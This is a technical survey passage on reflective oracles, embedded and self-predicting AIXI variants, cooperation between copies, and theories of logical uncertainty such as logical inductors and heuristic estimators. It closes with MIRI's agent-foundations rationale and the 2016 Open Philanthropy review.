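The reflective class closes this gap. Let ζ be the dominant policy that reflective players use as their belief about one another, and let ξ be the dominant environment for the same oracle. A machine with the oracle can estimate $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ to any accuracy and compare two actions with an oracle call, as reflective AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is in the policy class, so ζ dominates it and learns to predict it.

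They also correct Catt and colleagues' formula for the value of an action, which averages over policies using the weights from before the action. Suppose ζ gives equal weight to a policy that always saves money and one that always spends it. If the agent considers spending today, the formula still gives it an even chance of saving tomorrow. But only the spending policy would spend today, so an agent that conditions on its action should expect to keep spending.

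A second gap is the proof's assumption that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This condition concerns how far the agent's expected reward at the next step falls short of the best achievable. On average, the shortfall after the worst action the agent could take must not be much larger than the shortfall after the action it does take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it for any choice of classes.

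### Corrupted actions

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the two designs. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, uses one reflective Solomonoff predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and it plans only the current action:

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbf{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h\,a\Big]$$

Here ξ is the joint predictor and $\gamma_i$ is the weight of the reward $r_i$ at step i. A machine with the oracle can carry out this policy. If such a machine can also produce the environment, the class contains the true combination of agent and environment, and the agent's forecasts converge to the truth along the actual history.

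Predicting its own actions helps an agent that may lose control of them. Wyeth's example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Suppose a repair in such a room is worth 1 if the robot completes it and 0 if it malfunctions, and waiting outside is worth 0.6. The robot has malfunctioned on eight of its ten visits. A planner like AIXI values entering at 1 because it plans to go in and work properly, and it makes the same plan every time. Self-reflective AIXI predicts its own erratic behaviour, so it values entering at about 0.2 and stays outside.

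The difference depends on what the history records. If it records the action the robot intended, then corruption is an unreliable effect of that action, and AIXI can learn about it like any other feature of the environment. AIXI runs into trouble when the history records the corrupted action as its own. Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed a "hardened" AIXI that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen, so that it can attribute the corruption to the environment.

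Self-reflective AIXI needs no such addition, but it handles one case worse. Suppose a fault always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI can learn to choose the other action so that the fault produces the one it wants. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants, so the fault makes it take the wrong one every time. Wyeth considers this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control. That is a reasonable aim for a decision theory, but it doesn't help an agent with this fault.

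Wyeth also describes cases where the agent acts well despite corruption. If every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring, the agent's estimates of its actions' values converge to the true values, which account for future corruption. It then chooses a nearly optimal action whenever its choice has any effect.

### Sink or swim

The same distrust of its later actions can keep an agent from following a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

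Suppose staying on the island is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI plans both to jump and to swim, so it values jumping at 1. A one-step planner has to predict what it would do in the water. If it assigns a probability of 0.3 to swimming, it values jumping at 0.3 and stays. This prediction is wrong, because once in the water the agent would compare swimming with sinking and swim. But it never jumps, so it never finds out. An agent can have this problem even if it knows its environment perfectly, because the error is in its prediction of its own actions.

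The condition of being sensible off-policy can fail in this way. Wyeth argues that the condition amounts to an agent knowing that it would swim if it jumped, without ever having jumped, and that it nearly assumes the proof's conclusion.

He tried to replace it with a clearer assumption about self-trust. Let ψ be the true environment, which he takes to be deterministic, and let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the distribution over histories when the agent's own policy π acts in it. His theorem states that for every ε there is a δ such that, if

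$$\xi(h)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h,$$

the agent's policy is within ε of optimal. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof replaces the agent's expected rewards with the maximum over all possible later actions. This fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

Sink or swim provides a counterexample. If the agent always stays, $\psi^{\pi}$ assigns probability 0 to every history that includes a jump, so the assumption does not restrict forecasts of what happens after a jump. Those forecasts come entirely from the remaining δ of the predictor's probability. If this remainder predicts sinking, the agent stays and gets 0.5 instead of 1, even if δ is one in a million and the agent is almost certain of the correct description of itself. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen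 "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, but nobody has shown this.

### Exploration as a repair

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the problem by making the agent explore. The paper's version of Self-AIXI takes the action it considers best with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise picks an action at random. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action always has a probability of at least 0.05.

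The self-model then has to be accurate about unusual behaviour too. By the theorem on merging of opinions, the predictor's total error about the future tends to 0. Any series of three actions has a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Once the total error is far smaller than this, the error about what happens after those three actions must also be small. The same argument works for series of any fixed length, and discounting makes rewards far beyond that length unimportant.

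Kim and Lee conclude that in the long run the agent is within some ε of optimal, without assuming that it is sensible off-policy. The steps of their proof give an ε of about 2τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.001, this is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof requires the agent's hypothesis class to contain its own policy, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

Kim and Lee's main subject is AIQI, a related agent that does not model the environment. It predicts its own future reward after each possible action, then usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. These rewards depend on the agent's later behaviour, which depends on its predictor, so AIQI also needs a reflective oracle or something similar. With suitable settings, it too gets within any chosen ε of optimal. However, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail if it learns from another policy's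 history, because it then learns to predict the rewards that policy's later actions would bring.

Exploration is dangerous in sink or swim because the agent eventually jumps into the water, where it has a small chance of sinking at random. As with Thompson sampling, an agent that has drowned still counts as optimal under the guarantee.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) uses hypotheses called universes, which are probability distributions over whole histories of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent keeps a weighted mixture ρ of universes and updates it on both actions and percepts. From ρ it can extract a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next percept after an action.

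The framework includes two kinds of planner. The embedded Bayes-optimal agent uses only the environment model and chooses all its future actions, as joint AIXI does. A k-step planner chooses its next k actions and uses its self-model to predict the rest. When k is 1 and ρ is the reflective Solomonoff predictor, the k-step planner is essentially Wyeth's agent.

In the earlier examples, the Bayes-optimal agent would jump and swim, but it might also keep going back into the radiation, since it plans as if it will control its later actions. A two-step planner would also jump and swim, because it chooses both the jump and the action after it. If the crossing required ten choices that the agent did not trust itself to make, it might stay on the island. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that k-step planners approach unlimited planning for any k, but only under additional assumptions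 about ρ.

| Agent | Model of its own actions | Later actions | Can its class contain its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none | chosen | no |
| Joint AIXI | same mixture as percepts | chosen | no |
| Self-AIXI | separate mixture | forecast | yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Self-reflective AIXI | same mixture as percepts | forecast | yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Embedded k-step planner | same mixture as percepts | first k chosen, the rest forecast | yes, with a reflective oracle or universal inductor |

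For predictions to converge, ρ must dominate the true universe, which includes the agent and any other agents like it. Either a reflective oracle or the reflective universal inductor makes this possible. The inductor is narrower and supplies only the forecasts of one universal mixture, whose programs can call the inductor. For example, a program for a universe with two agents contains both agents' code and calls the inductor whenever either agent needs a forecast.

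Because the inductor limits how many calls a program can make, it suits k-step planners better than agents that plan without limit.

### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent's beliefs about universes can link its own policy to the behaviour of others. If the agent's policy and another player's policy each take 100 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated players needs about 200 bits. If the second player is a copy of the agent, 110 might be enough. The universe with the copy then has about $2^{90}$ times the weight it would have if the agent treated the two descriptions as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that with Solomonoff's weights, the agent's policy and its environment always have some positive dependence of this kind on average.

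This can change how the agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Let mutual cooperation pay 2 points each and mutual defection 1, and let a player who defects alone get 3 while the other gets 0. Suppose the agent gives a probability c to the other player being an exact copy that makes the same choice. Otherwise the other player is unrelated and cooperates half the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence about which kind of player it faces. Then the expected payoffs are:

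- cooperating: 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c
- defecting: c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − c

The agent cooperates if c is above one half, whereas reflective AIXI always defects in such a game.

This result depends on the choice of decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it would cause, and recommends defection even against a copy. An agent with the same mixture ρ could follow causal decision theory by updating its beliefs only on percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* chooses the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models also estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. The framework shows that an evidential reasoner can cooperate consistently, but it does not settle the dispute between the two theories.

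The choice between one mixture and two also matters less than it seems. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, a joint predictor and a pair of separate mixtures for actions and percepts give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. The joint predictor's hypotheses include a machine that combines the two mixtures, and the separate mixtures include the joint predictor's forecasts of actions and of percepts. Self-AIXI can therefore also learn that another player moves as it does. But in a one-shot game the agent has nothing to learn from, and a constant factor can decide the outcome.

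In repeated games, the framework replaces Nash equilibrium with subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if each agent's mixture dominates the true universe, play converges to an approximate equilibrium of this kind, in which each agent's forecasts of actual play are nearly correct.

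A stricter concept, embedded equilibrium, requires the agents to agree on a method for judging what would happen if one of them acted differently. Agents converge to it only under further conditions. Both concepts permit cooperation that no Nash equilibrium allows, but the theorems do not guarantee that similar agents will cooperate.

### Evaluating an action the agent almost never takes

As the agent learns its own policy, it becomes nearly certain what it will do next. To choose an action, however, it still has to predict what would follow from the alternatives. If ρ gave an alternative a probability of 0, conditioning on it would mean dividing by 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history a positive probability. Including one universe that behaves completely at random is enough to ensure this. The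 reflective Solomonoff predictor already meets the requirement.

If an action has positive probability, it is meaningful to ask what would happen if the agent took it, but the agent's estimate can still be unreliable. Suppose the agent's main hypothesis about itself is correct and gives an action a probability of one in a billion. Another hypothesis has a weight of one in a million and gives the action a probability of one half. When the agent conditions on taking this action, the second hypothesis gets 99.8 per cent of the weight, so the estimate comes almost entirely from a hypothesis the agent otherwise considers almost certainly false. If exploration kept the action's probability at 0.05 under the main hypothesis, the second hypothesis would get only about one part in 100,000 of the weight.

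Cooperation can depend on such small weights. Suppose that, after a long run of mutual cooperation, an agent gives 99.9 per cent weight to both players cooperating again, 0.08 per cent to both defecting and 0.02 per cent to the agent defecting alone. With the payoffs above, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points from defecting in the next round and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. If the two small weights were swapped, it would expect 2.6 points from defecting and would defect. Its record of cooperation fits both sets of weights almost equally well.

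An agent that read its own source code might become even more certain of its next action. Wyeth leaves open what happens to the agent's decisions when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to 0, and notes that researchers have not yet stated the problem precisely.

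## Mathematical facts inside a reflective agent's world-model

An agent built on a reflective oracle also has beliefs about mathematics, because its world may contain a screen that shows digits of pi or a rival whose next move depends on a theorem. These beliefs follow from the oracle's definition, though the papers on reflective oracles do not derive them.

### Asking about a proof search

For each sentence φ of arithmetic, let $T_\varphi$ be a machine that goes through all proofs from the axioms of PA, shortest first. It outputs 1 if it finds a proof of φ and 0 if it finds a proof of not-φ. If neither exists, it searches forever. It flips no coins and never calls the oracle.

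In the definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle's cutoff q for a machine lies between the probability that the machine outputs a 1 and 1 minus the probability that it outputs a 0. If PA is consistent, there are three cases for $T_\varphi$:

- PA proves φ. The machine is certain to output a 1, so both bounds are 1 and q is 1.
- PA refutes φ. The machine is certain to output a 0, so both bounds are 0 and q is 0.
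- PA does neither. The machine never outputs anything, so the bounds are 0 and 1, and q can be any number between them.

The oracle therefore leaves no uncertainty about any sentence that PA can decide, however long the shortest proof is. Probably nobody will ever know whether 3↑³3 starts with a 1 in decimal, but a single query at threshold 1/2 would settle it.

If PA can't decide a sentence, the cutoff is not evidence for or against it. For example, one reflective oracle may have a cutoff of 0.8 for "PA is consistent" and another a cutoff of 0.1, and both meet the definition. *Multibit reflective oracles* says that the oracle fills in such probabilities arbitrarily. Even a single oracle can have different cutoffs for the same sentence, such as 0.8 for one machine and 0.1 for a second machine that searches the same proofs in a different order.

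Changing the axioms changes which sentences are open. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so a machine that searches ZFC proofs has a cutoff of 1 for that sentence. If ZFC cannot settle "ZFC is consistent", the machine's cutoff for that sentence is arbitrary. The oracle reports what follows from a set of axioms but does not help decide which axioms to trust.

The agent can also learn about mathematics by watching the world. Suppose a screen shows a 1 at step n if the n-th string of symbols is a proof of a contradiction from PA, and a 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, the screen shows only 0s. The reflective predictor ξ gives the endless sequence of 0s some positive probability, because a short program prints it. As the 0s accumulate, ξ's probability that they will continue forever therefore tends to 1. The oracle's cutoff for the sentence "PA is consistent" also seems to measure the agent's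 confidence in PA, but it stays at its original value, such as 0.1, however many 0s appear. A logical inductor does worse than ξ here, since the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to something below 1.

### Making the values coherent

The cutoffs for different sentences need not be consistent with each other as probabilities. Suppose PA proves that A implies B but decides neither A nor B. The machines $T_A$ and $T_B$ are separate, so the oracle may have a cutoff of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Its cutoffs for φ and not-φ may also add up to 1.5.

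The remedy is to decide the sentences in order and let each search use the earlier decisions. *Dequantifying first order theories* does this with a simpler device, described below, but the method also works with a reflective oracle. Let T be a machine that reads a string of bits recording the decisions on the first n sentences. It adds those decisions to PA as extra axioms, then searches for a proof or refutation of the next sentence.

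Completion turns T into a machine that always outputs a bit. The bit is certain to be 1 if the decisions so far imply the next sentence, and 0 if they contradict it. Otherwise, either bit is consistent with the earlier decisions. So with probability 1, the resulting sequence of decisions is a complete, consistent theory. By Gaifman's theorem, the probability that a random theory of this kind contains φ is a coherent probability for φ.

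In the example, the process accepts A with probability 0.9 and must then accept B. If it rejects A, it accepts B with probability, say, 0.1. The coherent probability of B is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

So the reflective class contains coherent assignments for the whole of arithmetic, and a machine with the oracle can calculate them to any accuracy, which no ordinary program can do. If the oracle is limit computable, so are these assignments, and that is the best level of computability possible for a coherent assignment.

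*Dequantifying first order theories* likens its procedure to Demski's prior, but its probabilities may be worse. Demski's random draws give a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, whereas this procedure leaves undecidable sentences to the oracle. If the oracle's cutoff for such a sentence is exactly 0, the sentence gets probability 0 and no evidence could raise it, though the assignment would still be coherent. To copy Demski's process exactly, a machine would need a halting oracle to recognise when a sentence is consistent with the others.

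### The consistent guessing problem

The simpler device solves a problem that Scott Aaronson posed in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, which is to guess the output of a program that may output yes, output no or run forever. The guess must be right if the program stops, and can be either yes or no if it runs forever.

No computer program can solve this problem for every input, because another program could run the guesser on its own code and output the opposite of the guess. A reflective oracle can solve it. One can ask the oracle whether the program outputs yes with probability above 1/2, then save the first answer and reuse it if the question comes up again. A program that stops outputs yes with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle's answer must be correct.

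Consistent guessing is strictly easier than deciding which programs halt. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that no single method can turn every consistent guesser into a halting oracle. The proof starts by supposing that a machine M halts whichever consistent guesser it consults. An ordinary program can confirm that M halts with every consistent guesser. It lists the outputs of programs as they halt, which fix some of the guesses, and adds M's transition rules. Then it waits until "M halts" follows by propositional logic.

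Suppose some method turned every guesser into a halting oracle. We could then rewrite any machine that uses a halting oracle as one that uses a guesser, and whenever the rewritten machine halts, an ordinary program could confirm it. A halting oracle can determine whether that program ever succeeds, so it could decide halting for machines that use a halting oracle. This is impossible by the usual self-referential argument.

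A reader notes in the comments that the consistent guessing problem is a standard topic in computability theory. A device can solve it exactly when it can compute a model of PA, or equivalently a complete consistent extension of PA's axioms. By the low basis theorem, some of these devices are "low", meaning that an ordinary halting oracle can decide whether any machine using such a device halts. According to the comments, some reflective oracles are also low, and finding a reflective oracle is "pretty similar" to consistent guessing.

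The two problems are equally hard. A reflective oracle can guess consistently, as shown above. The other direction uses the tree of partial oracles that Leike and colleagues search for a reflective one. Every endless branch of this tree leads to a reflective oracle, and a program can detect in finite time that a branch has ended. At each fork, we give the guesser a program that follows both branches and outputs whichever one lasts longer. If only one branch is endless, the program stops and the guesser must pick that branch. If both are endless, either guess works. Following the guesses therefore leads to a reflective oracle.

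Choosing a reflective oracle is as hard and as arbitrary as choosing a truth value for every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. The random answers that prevent contradictions add no further computing power.

### The pi-digit screen again

PA decides every sentence of the form "digit number $10^{20+t}$ of pi is a 7", so the oracle is certain of each bit on the pi-digit screen before it appears.

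The agent still has to learn that the screen is showing the digits of pi. The guarantee for partial rules in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* covers this case, even if unrelated bits appear between the digits. Once the agent has learned the rule, it predicts the digits about as well as someone who has already calculated them.

Suppose that before each step, someone offers the agent a $0.30 ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is a 1. An agent that relies on a logical inductor's price of about $0.10 declines every ticket. A reflective agent that has learned the rule does better, buying about one ticket in ten and winning every time, but no physical agent could follow this policy.

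| Sentence | Reflective oracle, asked about a proof search | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| "Digit $10^{20+n}$ of pi is a 7" | 0 or 1 | about 0.10 on day n, for large n, if the digits look random |
| A theorem with a very long proof | 1 | tends to 1, with no general deadline |
| "PA is consistent" | any value from 0 to 1 | tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1 |
| φ and not-φ, if PA decides neither | may not add up to 1 when asked separately | sum tends to 1 |

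Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged the limitation when they presented reflective Solomonoff induction in July 2015. They wrote on their closing slide that the real world contains no reflective oracles and that real-world systems "will need to have uncertainty about mathematical facts". They applied this specifically to predictions about other predictors.

The two problems meet when a predictor has to model other predictors. Suppose two forecasting programs each have an hour to run, and each must predict the other's forecast. Neither can run the other's code to the end and still finish its own work. The other program's output is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi, that the forecaster can't calculate in time. A reflective oracle hides this difficulty by supplying the exact probability at once. Without the oracle, each program must make a sensible estimate of the result of a calculation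 it can't complete. A realistic theory of agents that model each other therefore seems to need a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Oracles with a time limit

An obvious next step is to weaken the oracle until a computer could simulate it. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* requires the oracle to be accurate only about machines that stop within a time limit.

In the simplest version, each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be accurate about any machine whose running time is polynomial in n. This fails because the oracle would have to know the output of every program that stops. For example, consider a program that stops after $10^{300}$ steps, and a machine that, given n, simulates the program for n steps and reports its output if it has stopped. Otherwise, the machine asks the oracle what the machine itself would output given $2^n$, and repeats the answer. Writing down $2^n$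 takes only about n steps, so the machine still runs in polynomial time. Starting from n = 10, the successive values of n are 10, 1,024 and $2^{1024}$, which is more than $10^{308}$. The third run therefore has time to finish the simulation, and under the reflective condition its answer is passed back to the first.

To prevent this, the definition gives the whole chain one time budget, f(n), where n is the length of the original input. Each machine may run for at most that long and may ask only about machines that keep to the same budget. If any machine in the chain exceeds it, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries are short enough to fit, so their answers need only a finite equilibrium, which a program can find in principle. The post therefore describes these oracles as computable. A commenter points out that the post's proof that they exist is not rigorous, but expects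 it to work.

The budget limits each machine's time, but the oracle still knows a great deal. Two theorems in the post show how much.

The first is about memory. Take a calculation that needs little memory but an enormous amount of time. Machine 1 carries out a few steps and then asks the oracle about machine 2, which starts from the point that machine 1 has reached. Machine 2 carries out a few more steps and asks about machine 3, and so on, like a long line of people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. Every machine runs only briefly. The last one outputs the result, and the reflective condition forces every earlier machine to output it too. The oracle therefore knows the result of any calculation whose working fits within the budget. (A commenter found the published proof of this theorem unclear.)

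The second theorem is about searches. Suppose we want to know whether any setting of 50 switches makes a logical formula true. A machine picks a setting at random and outputs a 1 if that setting makes the formula true. It outputs a 1 with probability 0 if no such setting exists and at least $2^{-50}$ if one does. One query with a threshold of $2^{-51}$ distinguishes the two cases, even though there are about $10^{15}$ settings.

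The memory theorem implies that an oracle with a modest but growing memory budget would still be certain of every digit on the pi-digit screen, which the post does not mention. In 1996 Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate a single decimal digit of pi without storing the earlier ones. Methods of this kind are very slow but need very little memory, roughly in proportion to the number of digits in the position. For digit number $10^{20+t}$, the memory required grows only about as fast as t, so a modest budget that grows with t is enough.

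As n grows, the known methods for finding the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 soon need far more memory than any such budget provides. The machine that calculates this digit then exceeds its limit, and the oracle may give any answer. The definition does not favour the Benford frequency of 0.301 over 0.9 as the probability that the digit is 1. Limiting the oracle therefore does not produce calibrated uncertainty, because its answers are certain for some questions and arbitrary for the rest.

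### A market that runs on a limited oracle

Calibration requires something that penalizes bad probabilities, such as the traders in logical induction. A design called an oracle inductor keeps the traders and uses a limited reflective oracle to set the prices.

An oracle inductor's beliefs on day t are a probability distribution P over strings of bits, where each bit stands for the truth value of some statement. To draw a string from P, the inductor does the following:

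1. With a small probability, $2^{-(t+3)}$, output a completely random string. This keeps every string's probability above zero.
2. Otherwise draw a random program to act as a trader, and a random budget b for it, where b has probability $2^{-b}$.
3. Run the trader for at most f(t) steps. It outputs a condition on the bits, such as "bits 3 and 7 are equal". If the trader might have exceeded its budget or broken another rule, replace its condition with one that is always true.
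4. Draw a string from P itself, conditional on the trader's condition being true, and output it.

The last step uses the distribution that the procedure is defining. The oracle makes this possible, as it does for the reflective predictor, by supplying probabilities that remain consistent when the procedure uses them.

For example, suppose there is only one bit and we ignore the random strings. Traders with a total weight of 0.2 bet that the bit is 1, traders with a total weight of 0.1 bet that it is 0, and the other 0.7 impose no condition. Then P(1) = 0.2 + 0.7 P(1), so the price P(1) is 2/3, which reflects the two-to-one ratio of the bets.

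Each trader spreads one dollar over the possible strings, as a distribution T, and receives T(x)/P(x) dollars if x is the true string. A trader that bets its dollar on a condition with probability 0.25 under P gains $3 if the condition is true and loses the $1 otherwise. This is the same as buying four ordinary shares at $0.25 each, so the scheme reproduces the trades of logical induction.

It also makes it easy to see why the traders cannot beat the market together. P is the weighted average of the traders' distributions, counting the random strings as one more trader. With weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the traders' total gain for any true string x is

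$$\sum_k w_k\left(\frac{T_k(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)}-1=0$$

apart from small errors in estimating P. One trader can gain only what others lose, and the budgets limit those losses. So no trader that runs within f(t) steps can exploit the market.

Logical induction has to ban traders that react abruptly to prices, but here the oracle can handle them. Suppose a trader acts like the liar machine by asking the oracle whether P(1) is above 1/2, then betting on 0 if the answer is yes and on 1 if it is no. If no other trader imposes a condition, the only solution is P(1) = 1/2, with the oracle answering at random.

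A trader that could ask the oracle about any machine could use the relay described above to obtain late digits of pi. The rules therefore let traders ask only about the inductor's own probabilities, for the current day and earlier days. These questions help with some searches, but no known method uses them to find late digits of pi quickly. The patient trader from the section on logical induction, which sells overpriced sevens and waits for each answer, never risks more than a dollar at a time. It can therefore trade in this market too, and could exploit a price that kept returning to $0.80. If the digits look random to all traders under these rules, the price of a seven should tend to $0.10.

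It is still a conjecture that oracle inductors have all the properties of logical inductors. In the new scheme a trader cannot lose more than a dollar a day, but two proofs about logical inductors use traders that might lose more. One proof is about conditional prices, and the other is about unbiased forecasts when answers arrive in time. A second conjecture is that neither kind of market is stronger than the other, because each can be exploited by some fast trader from the other scheme.

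### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Other researchers have approached unfinished calculations without any oracle. In 2016 Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed optimal polynomial-time estimators, which adapt the idea of an expected value to a reasoner with limited time. Their setting has a function f and, for each size k, a probability distribution over questions x of that size. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

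$$\mathbf{E}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbf{E}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k)$$

where the error ε(k) vanishes in a suitable sense as k grows.

Let x be a random number with k digits, and let f(x) be 1 if the xth digit of pi is a 7 and 0 otherwise. If a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s, a program that always outputs 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for a program that always outputs 0. If no program can do noticeably better in time polynomial in k, then 0.1 is an optimal estimate. As with the Benford test, this last condition is an unproved assumption.

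An equivalent test is that no fast program can find a pattern in the errors, meaning that the average of (P(x) − f(x))·S(x) tends to zero for every bounded polynomial-time S. These programs play the role that traders play in logical induction. The test implies approximate versions of many laws of probability. For example, the sum of optimal estimates of f and g is an optimal estimate of f + g.

Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for any bounded f if the program receives a short hint for each size k. The hint can specify the best program in a growing list of fast programs. The list's best score can only improve, and the total improvement is limited, so later additions eventually make little difference on average. Someone has to supply the hints, but a program that can generate random questions together with their answers can find them itself by testing the candidates on these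 examples and using the best. For example, it is easy to multiply two random primes and record the last digit of the smaller one, although recovering that digit from the product seems to be hard.

These existence proofs need no assumption about which problems are hard, though particular examples do. The claim that a constant guess is optimal for a bit hidden by a code, for instance, requires only the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

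The guarantee covers averages over questions of a given size, so it doesn't constrain the estimate for any one sentence. In that respect, it is weaker than the guarantee for a logical inductor, whose probability for each sentence converges. But it applies to a collection of questions at once, and it doesn't depend on the order in which answers arrive.

### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu start from how mathematicians guess and look for a heuristic estimator. This is an algorithm G that takes a mathematical quantity Y and a list of arguments π, which need not be proofs, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). The estimator treats quantities as unrelated until it is given an argument that connects them.

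For example, someone might estimate what share of whole numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6. A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6, so the default estimate is 1/4 × 1/6, or 1/24. Someone else then points out that both conditions require an even number. Half of all numbers are even, and among these, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/12, which is correct. The first estimate was reasonable given what the estimator had considered, and the new argument improved it without proving anything.

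A reflective oracle would return 1/12 immediately, and a logical inductor would learn it after enough trading. A heuristic estimator's answer depends on the arguments it has been given, so one can see why it gives its current estimate. This dependence also means that an opponent might push the estimate far from the truth by presenting only the arguments that raise it. A good estimator should resist such selective argument.

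Nobody has found a general algorithm that meets all the requirements. In 2024, Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest form,

$$G\big(Y-G(Y\mid\pi)\;\big|\;\pi\big)=0$$

They also consider stronger versions, which resemble the rule that today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation. It is hard to check whether a given estimator has these properties. It is easier to test whether its errors average to zero over some distribution of problems, but they found obstacles to achieving even this in two simple settings.

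In 2025, Neyman turned a related idea into a precise conjecture about circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. A circuit is exceptional if no string ending in n zeros still ends in n zeros after scrambling. For n = 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros, and a random scrambling would turn about a thousand of them into strings that also end in ten zeros. An exceptional circuit would be an extraordinary coincidence unless its structure explained it. The conjecture is that a fast program can check such explanations, accepting a short one for every exceptional circuit and none for 99 per cent of random circuits.

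The explanation does not have to prove that the circuit is exceptional, since the program may accept a few unexceptional circuits. If every true statement of this kind had a short proof, the conjecture would follow, because the proof could serve as the explanation. Most complexity theorists expect that some of these statements have no short proof, though nobody has proved this.

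## Whether the problem needs solving

Many results on logical uncertainty and reflective oracles came from MIRI, whose researchers hoped to use them to make highly capable AI systems safe. Other researchers with the same aim doubt that they need a theory of logical uncertainty.

### Trusting a smarter successor

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made the original case for solving the problem. They argued that an AI system faces logical uncertainty whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running some software.

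They worried most about more capable AI systems. People might build one that designs its own successors, and the outcome would then depend on how well it judged them. It can't check what a successor would do in every situation, because a successor it could check that fully would be no smarter than it is. It has to approve the design on more general grounds. LessWrong wiki's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew from the way it searched that it would choose moves aimed at winning.

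AIXI cannot describe this situation. If the successor is an ordinary program, AIXI already knows everything it would do, and if the successor is as powerful as AIXI, none of AIXI's hypotheses contains it. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, says it is easy to see that AIXI does not apply to reasoning of this kind. A reflective oracle lets an agent model such a successor, but only by removing the need to trust a calculation the agent can't do.

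Engineers already use formal proof to verify autopilot software, but proof is harder to use when a system must approve a successor that itself relies on proofs. Suppose a parent system reasons in PA and designs a successor that acts only when PA proves the action safe. To approve this design without checking each action, the parent needs the principle "if PA proves that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this about a particular action only if it can also prove that the action is safe. The parent would therefore have to check every action in advance.

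A parent with stronger axioms can trust a successor with weaker ones. For example, the parent can add to PA an axiom that whatever PA proves is true, and the parent's own designer can add a similar axiom about the parent. But each generation is weaker than the one before, so a system with ten layers of these axioms can start a line of only ten successors. Logical inductors later achieved approximate trust in their own future prices, but that is not the same as trusting a new design.

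Soares and Fallenstein did not expect practical systems to reason mainly by formal proof. They drew an analogy to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can run that search, but it explains what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar explanation for good reasoning before anyone built a system smarter than people.

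### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside computer scientists to assess five recent MIRI results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. That now looks much more likely than it did in 2016, because the most capable AI systems are based on deep learning.

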